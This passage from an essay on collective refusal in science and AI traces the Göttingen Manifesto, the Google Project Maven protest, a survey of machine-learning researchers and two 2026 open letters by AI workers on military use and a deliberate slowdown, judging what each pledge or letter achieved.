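A conditional pledge also leaves open what its signers should do while they wait for others to join. If disaster threatens only once a certain number of people are building, a signer can fairly say that stopping alone would be pointless. But if every builder adds a little to the danger, she adds to it for as long as she keeps building, like a household that leaves its waste pipe in the lake until nine others remove theirs. Someone who shares Coxon's view of pretraining might therefore sign the pledge and still have to change jobs.

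The author was unable to run the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

### What scientists have done together

In a declaration issued at Göttingen in April 1957, eighteen West German scientists promised unconditionally not to take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons in any way. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had played down tactical nuclear weapons as a development of artillery, and the scientists answered that each one could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, so a government that wanted a bomb would have had to build it without many of the country's best-known nuclear physicists.

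West Germany never built atomic weapons, but it had already renounced making them in 1954, three years before eighteen of its scientists signed the Göttingen Manifesto and refused to work on them. In 1958, its parliament still voted to equip the army to use American warheads in wartime. The eighteen had refused work that nobody was offering them, so they gave up much less than a pretraining team would by walking out. They did make nuclear arms a matter of public argument, and they avoided the assurance problem by all promising at once.

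#### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The employees changed Google's policy without a promise from anyone at a rival firm, but they did not stop the programme. The Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles. The policy change gave Google engineers who wanted no part in such work nearly seven years of what they asked for, but it did very little to keep AI out of drone warfare.

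The year after the protest, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The results suggest how many researchers thought they would protest in a similar way. Of those who answered, 59 per cent supported Google's decision to leave Maven and 9 per cent opposed it.

The researchers also asked respondents what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Among those who opposed such work, 75 per cent said they would avoid taking part, and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. Among all respondents, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in the media or online.

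These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Only 524 of the 3,030 people invited took part, and those who did were more likely than the others to work at universities, where they are unlikely to face the choice of resigning over a weapons project. They were predicting their own courage, which people tend to overestimate. They were also judging a weapon, not a general system that might cure diseases. Even so, anyone planning a joint refusal should expect the pattern the survey found, in which many more people would quietly avoid a project than would give up their jobs over it.

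#### The two letters of 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google then signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. They wrote that the department was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in, a strategy that could work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

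The employees had described an assurance problem between companies and tried to solve it by publicly telling one another what they wanted. They asked their employers to refuse but did not promise to stop work themselves. Within days OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, though it maintained that the agreement respected both limits.

In July a much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

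In the statement, the signers do not ask any company to slow down now, and they do not commit to stop work under any condition. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and said they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now. This makes some sense, because a company is more likely to stop if it can check that its competitors have stopped too.

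The list of names, however, is weak evidence of what researchers would give up. An Anthropic employee takes no great risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has signed. She does learn from the list that more than 1,200 people, many of them at rival companies, want a slowdown to be possible. But she still does not know how many of them would stop work, which matters if she is waiting for enough colleagues to refuse with her.
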